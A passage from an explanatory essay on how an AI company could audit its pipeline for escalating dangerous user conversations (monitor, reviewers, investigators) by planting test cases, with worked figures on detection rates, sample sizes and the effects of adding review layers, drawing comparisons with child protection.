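The EU's equivalent duty requires reports without undue delay. Such laws let a regulator notice when several companies have had the same problem, a pattern no single company could see. However, they mostly reveal failures that have already caused harm, so a company can comply fully and still know nothing about the dangerous cases its reviewers recently dismissed.

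### Following planted cases through the pipeline

An AI company can look for those dismissed cases by inventing dangerous cases, putting them into the pipeline alongside real ones, and recording where each one stops. Child protection can hardly use this method. A council could not easily invent a bruised child with a school, a doctor and a police history, and the staff who went looking for that child would have less time for real children. A company can easily create an account and a conversation, and can stop the case before it reaches the police.

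Suppose a company plants 100 cases that its own rules say staff should act on, and each layer passes on the same share as in the earlier three-layer example:

| Layer | Cases received | Cases passed on or acted on | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Reviewers | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| Investigators | 63 | 32 | 31 |

The company can now examine the cases lost at each layer. Of the 27 lost among the reviewers, perhaps 12 sat unopened in a queue and the reviewers read and dismissed the other 15. The unopened cases suggest too few staff or a failed hand-off, while the dismissed ones suggest a problem with the threshold, the training or the time allowed for each case.

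The company should also plant harmless cases that look alarming, such as a novelist's research into poisons. Otherwise, reviewers could get a perfect score by passing everything on. No AI company seems to have published results from testing its whole pipeline this way, so the test's value can only be inferred from how the pipeline works.

If the company planted 100 cases and acted on 32, the true rate for cases of this type could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 41%. To test a repair, it would need about 385 cases to reach investigators under each version of the process. That would give it a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of cases they act on. Only 63% of planted cases get that far, so it would have to plant about 610 for each version. It could save effort by sending some cases straight to the investigators, but these would not test the earlier hand-offs.

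Planted cases may also be easier than real ones, because their writers know what danger looks like and tend to include the obvious signs. Suppose only 60% of real dangerous cases resemble the planted ones, and the company acts on 32% of these but just 5% of the others, which are subtler. It would then act on about 21% of real dangerous cases, well below its test result. Writers could reduce this gap by working from cases that staff had missed, with identifying details changed, but they would still have no examples of dangers that nobody had discovered.

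Planting too many test cases would change the work they are supposed to measure. In the earlier example of 100,000 conversations, reviewers received about 1,009 flags, nine of them for real danger. If the company added 100 planted cases and the monitor flagged 90, the share of flags that looked dangerous would rise from about 0.9% to 9%. Reviewers would probably stay more alert if one flag in 11 were alarming than if one in more than a hundred were. Planting only two cases per 100,000 conversations would keep the share near 1%, but the company would need 50 such batches to plant 100 cases.

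Some of that extra alertness would be welcome. Airport security staff already see fake images of weapons among real X-ray scans, partly to keep them attentive. A company that wanted this benefit could keep running frequent tests, but it should expect worse results if it stopped.

Some failures would be hard to reproduce in a test. A case like Star Hobson's, with several weak signals spread over eight months, would need a planted account with eight months of history. The company also cannot find out what the police would do unless they agree to take part. And if managers use the results to punish individual reviewers, staff will protect themselves by escalating every doubtful case. It would be better to tell reviewers that tests take place and use the results to judge the process. Ideally, an outside body would write some of the cases so that the company cannot prepare for them.

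### When a repair becomes another layer

Many of these repairs add people to a case. A joint team, a senior official's approval and a new agency for dangerous children each create another hand-off and another colleague others can expect to act.

The effect of adding people depends heavily on what they can do. Suppose the company in the example adds a committee that must approve every referral to the police, and the committee approves 90% of the planted cases. The number acted on would fall from 32 to 29. Suppose instead that the company pays a team to reread the cases that reviewers and investigators dismissed, and the team can reopen cases but not close them. If it recovered a quarter of the 58 planted cases they dismissed, the number acted on would rise from 32 to 46 or 47. The team would be expensive because it would also have to reread many more harmless cases, and the original reviewers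 might become less careful because they knew the team would check their dismissals.

An organisation can limit the spread of responsibility by removing an old decision point whenever it adds a new one. If a joint team takes over decisions about significant harm, the hub should stop making them, and its staff should know who in the team is now responsible for each case. An AI company that appoints a risk owner for violent users should take the final decision away from the group that used to debate these cases. It could test the change by planting the same mix of cases before and after, and reverse it if staff didn't act on more of the dangerous cases afterwards.
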